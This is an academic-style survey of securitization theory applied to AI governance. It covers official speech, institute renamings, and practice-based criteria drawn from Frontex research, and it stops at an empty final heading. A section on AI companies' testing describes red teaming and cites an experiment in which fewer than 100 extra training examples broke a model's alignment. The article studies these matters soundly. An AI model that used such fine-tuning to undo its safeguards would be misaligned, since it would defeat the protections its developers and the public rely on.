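# Tracing AI securitization through budgets, staffing, procurement and organizational records

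## What securitization means, and why researchers look at records

In international relations, securitization is the process by which a government or society comes to treat an issue as a security threat, through words, administrative practice or both. Scholars have applied the concept to migration, epidemics, climate change and computer networks. The term comes from banking, where it means turning loans into tradable securities.

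Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the idea of securitization raises the question of whether states now handle the risks of AI systems as they handle espionage and weapons, or as they handle product safety and fair trading. Most research on this question analyses speeches and strategy documents. Researchers can instead read budgets, job postings, contracts, organization charts and released documents, and interview officials, to find out whether the work of government has changed. The case for this approach grew out of a dispute within securitization theory over whether someone must declare something a threat before a state can treat it as one.

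### The Copenhagen School account

Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace the idea to a 1989 working paper by Ole Wæver of the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen. Security scholars were then arguing about whether their subject should include poverty and migration as well as armies. Wæver objected that people usually treated security as a condition that exists before anyone mentions it, and assumed that more of it is better. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that something becomes a security problem when elites declare it to be one. A state representative who utters the word "security" claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against the development in question.

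Wæver took the mechanism from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that saying certain sentences is itself an action, as when someone promises by saying "I promise." Austin distinguished what a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying it (warn, promise, order), and what effect the words have on listeners (such as alarm or consent). A declaration of threat involves all three. A minister who calls a foreign company a danger to the nation describes the company, asks for powers against it, and may persuade listeners.

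Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde built this into a full model in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the founding text of the Copenhagen School. The steps come in a fixed order:

1. A securitizing actor speaks. Usually this is a political leader, though the model also allows for bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups.
2. The actor points to a referent object, the thing under threat, such as the state or a national identity.
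3. The actor claims that some development endangers the very existence of the referent object, and calls for urgent measures to stop it.
4. An audience, meaning the people whose agreement the actor needs, accepts the claim.
5. The actor takes emergency measures that the ordinary rules of politics would not have allowed.

Without the audience's acceptance, there is only a "securitizing move", which can fail. The British government's case for invading Iraq in 2003 follows the sequence, with a complication at the fourth step. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), drawing on work by the political scientist Paul Roe, reports that Tony Blair never won the public's moral support but did obtain Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough to go to war.

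Wæver deliberately defined security problems narrowly. A security problem must be able to undercut the political order of a state and so "alter the premises for all other questions", which is why it takes priority over them. Wæver warned that if scholars applied the word to every social ill, the concept would cover the whole political agenda. Researchers who look for security in administrative records run the same risk, because a sufficiently generous reader can find it in most of them.

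The model is weakest in its account of the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka summarize the criticisms that Buzan and his co-authors gave no usable test of acceptance, and that there are often several audiences, with the general public, political elites, technical officials and scientists each judging claims by different standards. One of the researchers they discuss proposed treating a policy change as the sign that an audience has agreed. Applying that test already requires administrative evidence, but policy changes by degrees, and it is not clear how much change is enough. McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, added that the framework confines attention to dominant speakers and the moment when they intervene. An analyst who looks only for such moments could miss a gradual change, such as a budget line that doubles over four years.

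### Securitization without speech

The political sociologist Didier Bigo went further and denied that securitization requires speech. Léonard (2011), in *FRONTEX and the Securitization of Migrants through Practices*, quotes his claim that it is possible to securitize certain problems without discourse, and that "the military and the police have known that for a long time". Bigo focuses on security professionals such as police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, who share ways of producing knowledge about threats and a habit of secrecy. They profile populations, calculate risks, invent categories and prepare for events that have not happened. When a new matter reaches them, they apply the methods they already have. In this way, migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking came to form what Bigo calls a "security continuum", and other ways of seeing them, for instance as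 matters of social inequality, became less influential.

In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues (2010) call this a sociological approach. They treat speech as one kind of practice and give equal weight to know-how, gestures and technology. They also observe that people who talk about security often avoid the vocabulary of emergency and present a certain order of things as natural. An analyst who searches speeches for alarm will miss this kind of talk.

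Léonard points out that Bigo starts from security professionals but never defines what makes a practice a securitizing one. The Copenhagen School, by contrast, defines the speech act fairly precisely and leaves open who may perform it. Bigo's approach works tolerably for migration, because everyone knows who the border guards are. It is awkward for AI, because the main government bodies are a unit of a science ministry in Britain and part of a measurement agency in the United States, and whether their staff count as security professionals is one of the things a researcher wants to find out. Researchers therefore need a test for the practices themselves, and Léonard proposes two criteria.

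The best-known name for such routines, "little security nothings", comes from Huysmans's *What's in an act?* (2011). These are practices and devices that look banal, and in Huysmans's account they have heavily displaced the dramatic speech acts of the Copenhagen model. An extra clearance requirement in a job posting for AI engineers might be one, or a new box on a reporting form. Huysmans asks what a political act could be in a process so diffuse. Opponents can answer a minister who gives a speech, but a box on a form has no obvious author for them to answer. If each item is so minor, no single one proves much, so researchers have to collect many and see whether they support the same conclusion.

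Thierry Balzacq came to policy instruments through the question of the audience's role in securitization. Balzacq (2005) objected that a speech-act view is a poor basis for studying security in real situations, and put the audience at the centre, together with context and power. *The Policy Tools of Securitization* (Balzacq 2008) argued that securitization can occur or evolve without the assent of any identifiable audience, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier position. The later article avoids the difficulty by shifting the study from what officials say about a threat to the instruments they use against it and what those instruments do.

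Balzacq studied the European Union's exchange of information against terrorism. A "tool of securitization", in Balzacq's sense, is a device that embodies a particular picture of a threat and organizes public action around it. A database of suspects is an example, since somebody had to decide who belongs in it and which facts about them matter. Balzacq also found that linking databases widened the reach of security officials and helped turn some other staff into security professionals.

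Emergency measures are also an unreliable sign of securitization. Tugba Basaran studied airport waiting zones, which look like exceptional spaces, and found that governments often create such spaces through ordinary laws, according to a summary by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka. By the same reasoning, a routine appropriation can fund a security policy, and a researcher who looks only for emergency powers may miss it.

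Even Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, accept that when a threat is persistent or recurrent, no new drama is needed because the securitization has become institutional. In the Netherlands, their example, an official who mentions dikes doesn't need to add that the matter is urgent. Once an agency has staff, legal powers and an annual budget, its work continues whether or not ministers repeat the original warning. Léonard found this pattern in the European Union, where an analysis of speeches alone would have missed it. EU institutions spoke of asylum and migration mainly as humanitarian issues, but all the main activities of Frontex, the border agency that began work in 2005, qualified as securitizing practices.

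Officials may say little about a threat because they have settled how to deal with it, because they are keeping the work secret, or because they do not regard it as a threat. Budget and staffing records can help distinguish these explanations, though they help least with secret work. AI policy is also much younger than European migration policy was when Frontex opened. So a researcher who attributes official silence about AI to institutionalization has to show when officials settled how to deal with the threat, not just that ministers stopped mentioning it.

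Speech and records also overlap. Organizations write job postings to attract applicants and budget justifications to win money. An executive order changes what agencies must do by its wording alone, which makes it a speech act in Austin's strict sense. Vuori (2025) defends the older theory on much the same ground in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, arguing that declarations alter rights and duties. The important question here is how far a document commits an organization. An appropriation allows an official to sign a contract, whereas a speech may commit a government to very little.

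### The two institutes and their names

Much of the evidence about AI comes from two small government bodies, both of which have changed their names. One is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the other is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

| Date | United Kingdom | United States |
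|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce, which becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce in September | |
| November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute (AISI) | The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute (still AISI) | |
| June 2025 | | The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
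| Autumn 2026 | | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British change on 14 February 2025, the day the Munich Security Conference opened. The initials stayed the same, so "AISI" in a British document can stand for either name, depending on the document's date.

The American institute lost the word "safety" from its name at a late stage. On 29 May 2025 Axios reported, in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, that the administration had in mind a name that kept the word, and that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Within days Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards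 and Innovation* reports that he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the first task on the new centre's list was to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, according to the copy reproduced by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American science policy. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as welcoming a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

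The next change came with Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump wanted the change because he believed AI's only problem was branding. CAISI became CAISSI that autumn, and the new name already appears on draft guidance that NIST has opened for comment until 22 February 2027.

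The stated work hardly changed. In a slide from June 2025, NIST described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". In the first task, the 2026 wording refers only to NIST staff and no longer mentions the Information Technology Laboratory, a division of NIST. That might be an editorial cut or the result of a reorganization, and it is impossible to tell which from the wording.

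Renaming on this scale also damages the records. Agencies rewrote old web pages in place. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) has a creation date of June 2017 and a modification date of 30 September 2026, the day after the order. NASA's *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) has a publication date more than two years before the order that prompted its title. A count of federal job postings or contracts containing the words "artificial intelligence" could fall sharply in the autumn of 2026 only because the term changed. Searches have to include both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", and archived copies are safer to use than live pages.

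Britain changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and four months later the United States changed "safety" to "standards and innovation". The American change does not look like a retreat from security, because the centre's current tasks include evaluating capabilities that may endanger national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, checking adversaries' systems for backdoors, and working with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. But a task list only describes intended work, and it doesn't show how many people work on each task.

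### Four combinations of speech and practice

In 2003 Buzan and Wæver defined securitization as a successful speech act through which a political community comes to treat something as an existential threat (quoted in Stritzel 2007). How a community talks about something can differ from how it treats it, so Léonard, following Bigo, recommends comparing official discourse with everyday practice. Discourse and practice may each have moved toward security or not since a given starting date, which gives four possible results.

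| Official speech | Administrative practice | Research question |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Which moved first, and did one bring about the other? |
| Changed | Unchanged | Is the new language a relabelling, or does it announce work that has yet to start? |
| Unchanged | Changed | Who is doing the new security work, and why has nobody announced it? |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Did securitization never begin, did it fail, or was it complete before the starting date? |

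When both official speech and security measures have changed, the Copenhagen model would lead researchers to expect that the speech came first. Bigo's account also allows for professionals to take up an issue before ministers speak about it. The order is hard to establish because officials plan budgets long before they publish them. An increase published three months after a speech may have been decided before it, so researchers need the date of the decision as well as the date of the document.

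A sceptic about AI securitization would predict new language with no new practice. But any real change also looks like this in its early months, before the money arrives and the recruits start work. How long to wait before calling the change merely verbal is a matter of judgment, and it is better to fix the interval before looking at the data. The American renaming of 2026 is a poor example of securitizing language without new practice. The listed tasks barely changed, but the term "super intelligence" does not describe a threat, so the language had not moved towards security either.

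In the opposite case, practice changes while speech does not. Only records or interviews can uncover this, which is the main reason researchers look at records. It is also the case in which researchers are most likely to see what they hoped to see, because no minister has said anything that would confirm or contradict the finding. Spending on AI testing, for example, might rise simply because a government is spending more on all kinds of AI. To count as securitization, the new work has to differ in character from the old, and growth alone does not establish that.

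Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka observe that securitization research has dealt largely with successful cases, which leaves few examples of issues where nothing changed. A study's starting date also affects how much change it finds. A study of the British institute that begins in March 2025 treats the word "security" in its name as normal and may report no change, while one that begins in 2023 would report a large change.

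## What studies of official speech have found about AI

Researchers know much more about how governments talk about AI than about how they administer it. Two studies apply securitization theory directly to official texts on AI. One covers American documents, and the other compares policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China. Other papers and commentaries track the disappearance of the word "safety" from institute names and summit declarations.

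### Threats and risks in American documents

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 texts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the news media. A text qualified if it came through an established channel and its author had the authority or influence to shape public debate. To find government texts, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. For news media, they chose CNN and *The New York Times*.

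They then labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", using the text-analysis program Atlas.ti. They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. The program counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. The most common codes were "security", with 1,367 uses, and "risk", with 1,135, while "threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255.

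The main finding is that American officials securitize AI in two ways. Threat-based speech names an opponent, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk-based speech describes conditions that might lead to harm, often without identifying an opponent, and calls for precautions and lasting regulation. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which people compromise and weigh AI against other goods. Only two of the 25 texts treated AI as a matter of ordinary politics, one of them a 2024 speech by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state.

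The contrast is clearest between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of all codes in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. The report also mentions China 696 times.

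Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to institutions, since a security commission can be expected to write about adversaries. They also consider whether it depends on the president, because most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this evidence inconclusive, and the two explanations are hard to separate with so few documents. An order Trump signed in 2020 reads more like the risk-based texts, which slightly supports the institutional explanation.

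They searched for documents about security, risk and threats, though they also included texts with contrary views. A high count for "security" in such a collection is therefore weak evidence of how prominent security is in official talk about AI as a whole.

They found a different pattern, which they call macrosecuritization, among scientists and technical organizations. These speakers present AI as a danger to all of humanity and treat national security problems as parts of that larger danger. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One exception was the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay described a threat to the United States and the "free world" from rivals such as China.

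In this account, each kind of speech has different causes. Geopolitical rivalry and the habits of defence institutions encourage talk of threats. Administrative agencies turn extraordinary worries into routine business, partly because they already have regulatory tools, so they favour talk of risk. Macrosecuritization depends on scientists who use their expertise to draw in governments and international bodies.

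They infer both good and bad consequences. A state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons may require safeguards that protect other countries too. A state that secures its companies' models against Chinese theft may also keep them from terrorists. But a state that mainly wants to win a race has reason to take less care, and in the extreme case a rival might attack its data centres before it could finish. Threat-based speech can also sustain a permanent sense of crisis and divert money from other priorities, while risk-based speech can make insecurity seem normal. On balance they prefer risk management, with AI eventually returning to ordinary politics. They base these conclusions on theory and historical precedent, such as the American decision to give up biological weapons. They did not measure what happened after any of the 25 texts appeared.

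### What "safety" means in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked why governments that all promise "safe" AI regulate it so differently. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then turned each jurisdiction's texts into a semantic network, a map that links words that tend to occur near each other.

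Their program first merges set phrases such as "high risk" into single units. It then moves a window of 15 units along the text, one step at a time, and records which words share a window. Common words meet often by accident, so the program compares the number of shared windows with the number that chance would produce. The measure is called normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

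Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they only appear together. Guo and Zhang discarded pairs with negative scores, but kept some frequent pairs that include very common words such as "safety", since such pairs tend to score low on this measure.

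In the finished network, they took the word with the most links to show what a government regards as the main object of its policy, and words linked to other well-connected words to show where it exercises power. They also listed the highest-scoring neighbours of "safety".

| Texts | Closest neighbours of "safety" (NPMI) | Windows containing the closest neighbour | Of these, windows also containing "safety" |
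|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.517), security (0.319) | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | 15 | 14 |
| China | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to be certified, much like a medical device. The central terms in its network include "conformity assessment" and "notified body" (an organization that certifies products). American texts treat safety as engineering performance and spread risk management across fields such as education, employment and finance. In China, safety means social stability, and the state pursues it by controlling what AI systems generate, which providers must register and label.

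The American result is the weakest. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15, so each association seems to rest on a single occurrence, perhaps in the same list of desirable qualities. "Harm" shares 147 windows with "safety", so that association is much better supported, though its score is only 0.182. "Security" ranks tenth on the American list, with a score of 0.154.

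The European result is based on far more text. The AI Act's standard wording, which repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights together, may partly explain the result, but that wording is itself part of the tradition of product regulation that Guo and Zhang describe.

Guo and Zhang report that Chinese policy removes the boundary between technical safety and national security, and that the word *anquan* connects the two. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer technical vocabulary, explains that Chinese has long used *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". Part of the overlap therefore comes from the language, and comparing *anquan* with "safety" alone compares a word for two concepts with a word for one of them. The link between *anquan* and stability is also not much stronger than its links to evaluation and to rights and interests (0.225).

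Guo and Zhang derive from these differences what they call structural incommensurability, meaning that the three governments use the same words for different objects and have no common measure for translating one government's results into another's. Officials can read each other's documents and sincerely agree on principles, but cooperation would still fail in implementation because "safety" leads to a certification procedure in one place and a content-control procedure in another.

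The networks support the claim that emphasis differs, but showing that cooperation is blocked would need a different test, such as an attempt by two governments to recognize each other's evaluations of the same model. Researchers who start from similar documents can be more hopeful. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) codes national policy documents and company papers from both countries to identify areas where they might cooperate.

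### The decline of "safety"

Neither study tests whether official language changed when the institutes changed their names. The latest texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite are from 2024, and Guo and Zhang combine three years that include a change of American administration. Evidence on this question has to come from other work, much of which is commentary.

The most useful study for Britain, *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung 2025), concerns an earlier change. It found that after powerful generative models were released in late 2022 and early 2023, a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity led the UK to alter its approach to governing AI. Much of the language that the Copenhagen School would recognize as securitizing therefore appeared while the official word was still "safety".

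Commentators disagree about what that renaming meant. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, it removed civil society's concerns from the institute's remit. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's social effects, describes a pivot towards national security. In the same article, the AI Security Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, says its focus "from the start has been on security".

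Later official language does not fully fit either account. Ten days after the renaming, a minister warned in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In March 2026, the DSIT minister Narayan (2026) still spoke of advancing "the scientific field of AI safety" in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*.

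In international meetings, talk of "safety" mostly gave way to talk of growth. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a discourse analysis of AI executives, traces the change from the first summit, at Bletchley in 2023, through Seoul to Paris in February 2025. Governments added innovation to the agenda at Seoul, and in Paris Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Participants in Paris had to present their work on security threats in nearby hotels, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The declaration from the 2026 Delhi summit mentions "potential security aspects" but contains neither "risk" nor "safety", as CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* notes. Lawfare describes a similar turn from risks to benefits in the G7's 2025 statement on AI. In Britain, MLex's *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed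 safety as UK government's prime concern* reports that "sovereignty" became the government's priority.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, notes that each renaming of an institute or summit had its own cause, but finds that the renamings share a direction, away from making pre-release checks for catastrophic risks the main public theme. This reading is more defensible than one of a general move from safety to security.

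People can also invoke "security" to argue for doing less about AI's dangers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI urged a plan that would strengthen national security, and Google wrote that policy would decide a global competition. In such submissions, the referent object is America's lead over China, and regulation appears as a threat to it. A researcher who codes every mention of national security as evidence that a government fears AI will misclassify these texts.

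"Safety" and "security" are unreliable markers in any case. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "safety" for preventing harm that a system does to the world around it, and "security" for protecting the system from attackers. Much of the British institute's work doesn't fit either definition well. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud is an adversary, which suggests security, but the victim is a member of the public, which suggests safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under "safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have stretched "safety" to cover tests of what a model can do, displacing the stricter assessments that defence engineers expect.

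Automated analysis has the same problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores AI policy texts at scale and treats "safety and security" as a single category, with topics ranging from threat evaluation to NIST's standards work.

American legislation suggests that the security emphasis is older than the recent renamings. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) covers 147 AI-related laws or parts of laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from defence authorization acts and applied to national security. This is partly a matter of convenience, since Congress passes a defence authorization act every year and members attach many things to it. Even so, an analyst who relied on presidents' speeches would have missed how much AI law was already defence law.

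The official position has also changed since the two main studies collected their texts. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured leaving commercial development alone so that America could win an AI race, but by 2026 the administration's policy had become more cautious, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

### Speech as evidence

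Speech is the best evidence of how officials justify a policy. A budget table may show that an agency received more money for testing AI, but it rarely shows whether officials had Chinese espionage or faulty medical software in mind.

Speech also has a known audience and date. The British government announced its institute's new name as security officials gathered in Munich, days after declining to sign the Paris summit declaration. A researcher can tell from that occasion whom ministers hoped to impress. The exact date also helps show whether the words or the administrative change came first.

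The main weakness of studying official speech is that alarming language and government power need not go together. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the 2019 commission report as threat-based and Biden's order as risk-based, but the commission could only advise. The order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results under the Defense Production Act, a law Congress passed during the Korean War. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard such reporting as normal politics, comparable to the rules for medicines and aircraft. That is a reasonable view of the duty itself, but its legal basis suggests otherwise, and a count of codes captures neither the duty nor its legal basis. They also write that concern about AI drew the Department of Homeland Security further into the subject. Their method cannot check this claim about practice because they coded no staffing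 or spending records.

Guo and Zhang's measure of where power lies has the same problem. "Notified body" scores highly in the European network because of the words around it, so its score would be the same even if no such body had yet hired an inspector. They acknowledge that policy texts "represent the codified ideal of governance, not necessarily its enforcement", and recommend fieldwork to find out whether the differences persist in daily administration.

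In the United States that gap may be wide. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that policy and implementation risked diverging, partly because many skilled staff had left. The AI order then in force gave the Department of Homeland Security until 2 July to plan the cyber defence of federal systems. A discourse analyst can code that deadline as soon as the order appears, but the order does not show whether the department had enough staff to meet it.

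Unannounced work is even harder to study this way because it leaves no text to code. Narayan said in an answer that the British institute works with "the national security community" but gave no details. If Hogarth is right that the institute concentrated on security from the beginning, it did so for more than a year before its name reflected this, and the pivot Birtwhistle described was largely a change of label. More quotations from either of them would not settle the matter, but a list of the institute's teams and projects from before February 2025 might.

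## Criteria for recognising securitization in administrative practice

A researcher can use a list of an institute's teams and projects only with a rule for deciding which of them do security work. The most developed rule comes from research on Frontex, the EU agency that coordinates national border guards. Léonard tested each task the agency had carried out in its first five years against two written criteria.

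### Léonard's two criteria

Léonard set official speech aside partly because the securitization of migration had already become institutional, and partly because the EU has no president or government to issue dramatic warnings. An analyst who looks for such warnings may therefore never find one.

Léonard then needed a definition of a securitizing practice, and built one on Balzacq's idea that a policy tool embodies a picture of a threat. A securitizing practice is an activity whose own qualities lead observers to conclude that it addresses a security threat. If a government sends tanks to deal with a problem, people will think the problem is dangerous whatever ministers say about it. Two kinds of practice have this effect:

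1. practices that governments usually deploy against accepted security threats, such as terrorism, drug trafficking or invasion;
2. practices that are out of the ordinary for the issue in question.

An activity needs to meet at least one of the two criteria. "Out of the ordinary" covers much more than the emergency measures described by the Copenhagen School. A practice qualifies if the authorities have never or rarely applied it to this issue in this political setting, even if it is lawful and unhurried and other governments have used it before. Léonard chose this broad reading because it fits a view of security as a continuum from the normal, through the troublesome and the risky, to threats against survival.

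### Applying the criteria to Frontex

The 2004 regulation that founded Frontex gave it six main tasks, and Léonard found grounds for calling every one of them securitizing.

| Task | Example | Léonard's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Joint border operations | Sea patrols by several states; about €40 million for joint operations in 2009 | States traditionally patrol together against attack, piracy or drugs; unusual sophistication; disputed legality |
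| Training border guards | Courses on forged documents and air-naval surveillance | The courses reinforce the idea of borders under threat |
| Risk analysis | Country reports; a situation centre from 2009 | Such centres had previously monitored armed conflict and terrorism |
| Research | Events on biometrics and drones | The technology comes from security work |
| Emergency assistance | Teams of guards that member states must supply on request | Resembles a mutual-defence pact; new to migration |
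| Joint return flights | A 2009 flight, organized by Austria with eight other countries, that deported 50 people to Nigeria | Unprecedented level of coordination |

The evidence is strongest for joint operations. By early 2010 national governments had listed 26 helicopters, 113 vessels and 22 aeroplanes that they were willing to lend one another. Some of the forces involved, such as Spain's Guardia Civil, have semi-military status. Lawyers doubted that the sea patrols respected the rule against returning people to places where they face persecution, because they made no provision for asylum-seekers among the passengers.

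Other parts of the argument depend on resemblance or vocabulary. Frontex described its information as "intelligence", a word that does not appear in its founding regulation, and Léonard counts this choice of word as securitizing in itself, even though the study had set language aside. The training argument is also weak, since border guards would learn to spot forged passports under almost any policy. Léonard concludes that the return flights meet both criteria but argues only for the second when analysing them. An advantage of written criteria is that readers can find such slips.

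Léonard concluded that Frontex had contributed significantly to a securitization of migration that was already under way, but did not call the agency an important securitizing actor. Member states had created it, set its powers and supplied most of its equipment. An AI institute could likewise carry out security work that another department designed, so researchers should record who commissioned each activity as well as who performs it.

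### The revised second criterion

In *The Securitization of Migration in the European Union*, Léonard and Kaunert returned to Frontex and compared its work in two periods of high migration, 2005–2006 and 2015–2016. They kept the first criterion but replaced "out of the ordinary" with cooperation with traditional security bodies, such as the military and police. They do not explain the change, but it makes the test easier to apply, because checking whether an agreement names NATO takes less judgment than deciding what is unusual.

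In 2006 Frontex coordinated patrols off the Canary Islands as part of a €3.5 million operation. Two weeks after the official start, only one vessel, a Portuguese corvette, was at work. Between January and August 2016, the agency's operation in Greece alone deployed 667 officers and 19 vessels. Frontex also placed liaison officers with a NATO naval force in the Aegean, passed information from interviews with migrants to the EU police agency Europol, and discussed terrorism with African governments in meetings about border intelligence. Léonard and Kaunert conclude that the agency moved towards the military end of the continuum.

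The growth in ships and officers is weak evidence that the agency's work became more like security work, because more than a million people reached Europe in 2015 and almost any border policy would have needed larger operations. The work with NATO is better evidence because it changed the kind of organization involved. The continuum lets researchers describe such a shift, which a yes-or-no test does not, but it has no units, so they cannot say how large the shift was.

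### Two dissenting accounts

Boswell (2007), in *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11*, argued that neither speech nor practice in European migration control had become securitized after the attacks. Politicians tried to connect migrants with terrorism, but the connection was hard to sustain. A 2001 British law let the government detain foreign terrorist suspects it could not deport. A review committee then reported that nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities were British, so deportation powers were no use against them. In Spain, most of the suspects held after the 2004 Madrid bombings were Moroccan, yet the new government then legalized more than 700,000 irregular migrants, of whom Moroccans were the largest group.

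Boswell found that practice changed in the opposite direction from the one securitization scholars expected. Counter-terrorism officials sought access to databases that immigration authorities had built for their own purposes, such as records of visas and asylum-seekers' fingerprints. Boswell denies that this changed the immigration agencies' aims. They had to keep irregular migrants out while admitting workers, students and tourists, and better data might expose their failures, so they had reasons to resist. The evidence that they did resist is slight, and comes mostly from organization theory and accounts of a disorganized British Home Office. Which agency uses the other's data matters for AI too, because an intelligence service could start reading a science ministry's test results while the ministry's own staff work exactly as before.

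Neal (2009), in *Securitization and Risk at the EU Border*, disagrees with Léonard about Frontex, arguing that the agency arose from the failure of EU attempts to link terrorism, migration and borders after 2001. He proposes risk as an alternative way to understand it. Léonard reports Neal's view that the agency's risk model can be read as "the opposite of securitization", and concedes that the answer depends on how one defines security. An annual risk report is a securitizing practice under Léonard's broad definition, but ordinary administration under a narrow one that requires a threat to survival.

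More research on Frontex will not settle that disagreement. Much government work on AI is also called risk assessment, so a researcher has to choose a definition before coding and report how the results would differ under the other one. Coding activities separately also helps, because one agency can treat similar problems differently. *Differentiated security approaches to visa overstay and irregular border crossings* (2021) compares two forms of irregular migration in Frontex's annual risk reports from 2015 to 2020, and a single verdict on the agency would hide any difference between them.

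### AI companies' testing as a security practice

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) have applied the practice-based approach to AI, though they studied companies, not governments. In *Security practices in AI development*, they ask why people accept developers' claims that their language models are safe. Developers commonly "align" a model by having people rank alternative answers, training a second model to predict the rankings, and using its scores to adjust the first. Testers then try to provoke harmful answers (red teaming), and the developers retrain the model on what the testers find.

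Spelda and Stritecky argue that this cycle cannot guarantee safety because people's rankings are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. They also cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 additional training examples broke a model's alignment. In their view, companies use security practices in Bigo's sense, routines that manage unease, to fill the gap between what the methods can do and what the public wants.

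To show this, they use a scheme that Balzacq and colleagues developed for counter-terrorism tools. It covers a tool's design, the actions it organizes, the public action it leads to and the image of the threat it conveys. The design is the model trained on human preferences, which research suggests represent only some social groups. The action is red teaming, whose procedures are often loosely defined. The public action is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which gave red teaming a role in finding dangerous capabilities. They conclude that these practices together changed the public image of AI safety and led the government to accept product development methods as sufficient protection.

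This is securitization in a different sense from Léonard's. Onlookers may conclude from a naval patrol that migrants are dangerous, but from a company's red teaming that its product is under control. A study that counted both as evidence that states treat AI as a threat would combine practices that convey opposite messages. The causal claim is also unproven. Spelda and Stritecky raise the possibility that red teaming entered the order through a successful partnership between government and industry. They rely on technical papers and public statements, but drafts of the order or interviews with the officials who wrote it could help decide between the two explanations.

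### Problems in applying the criteria to AI

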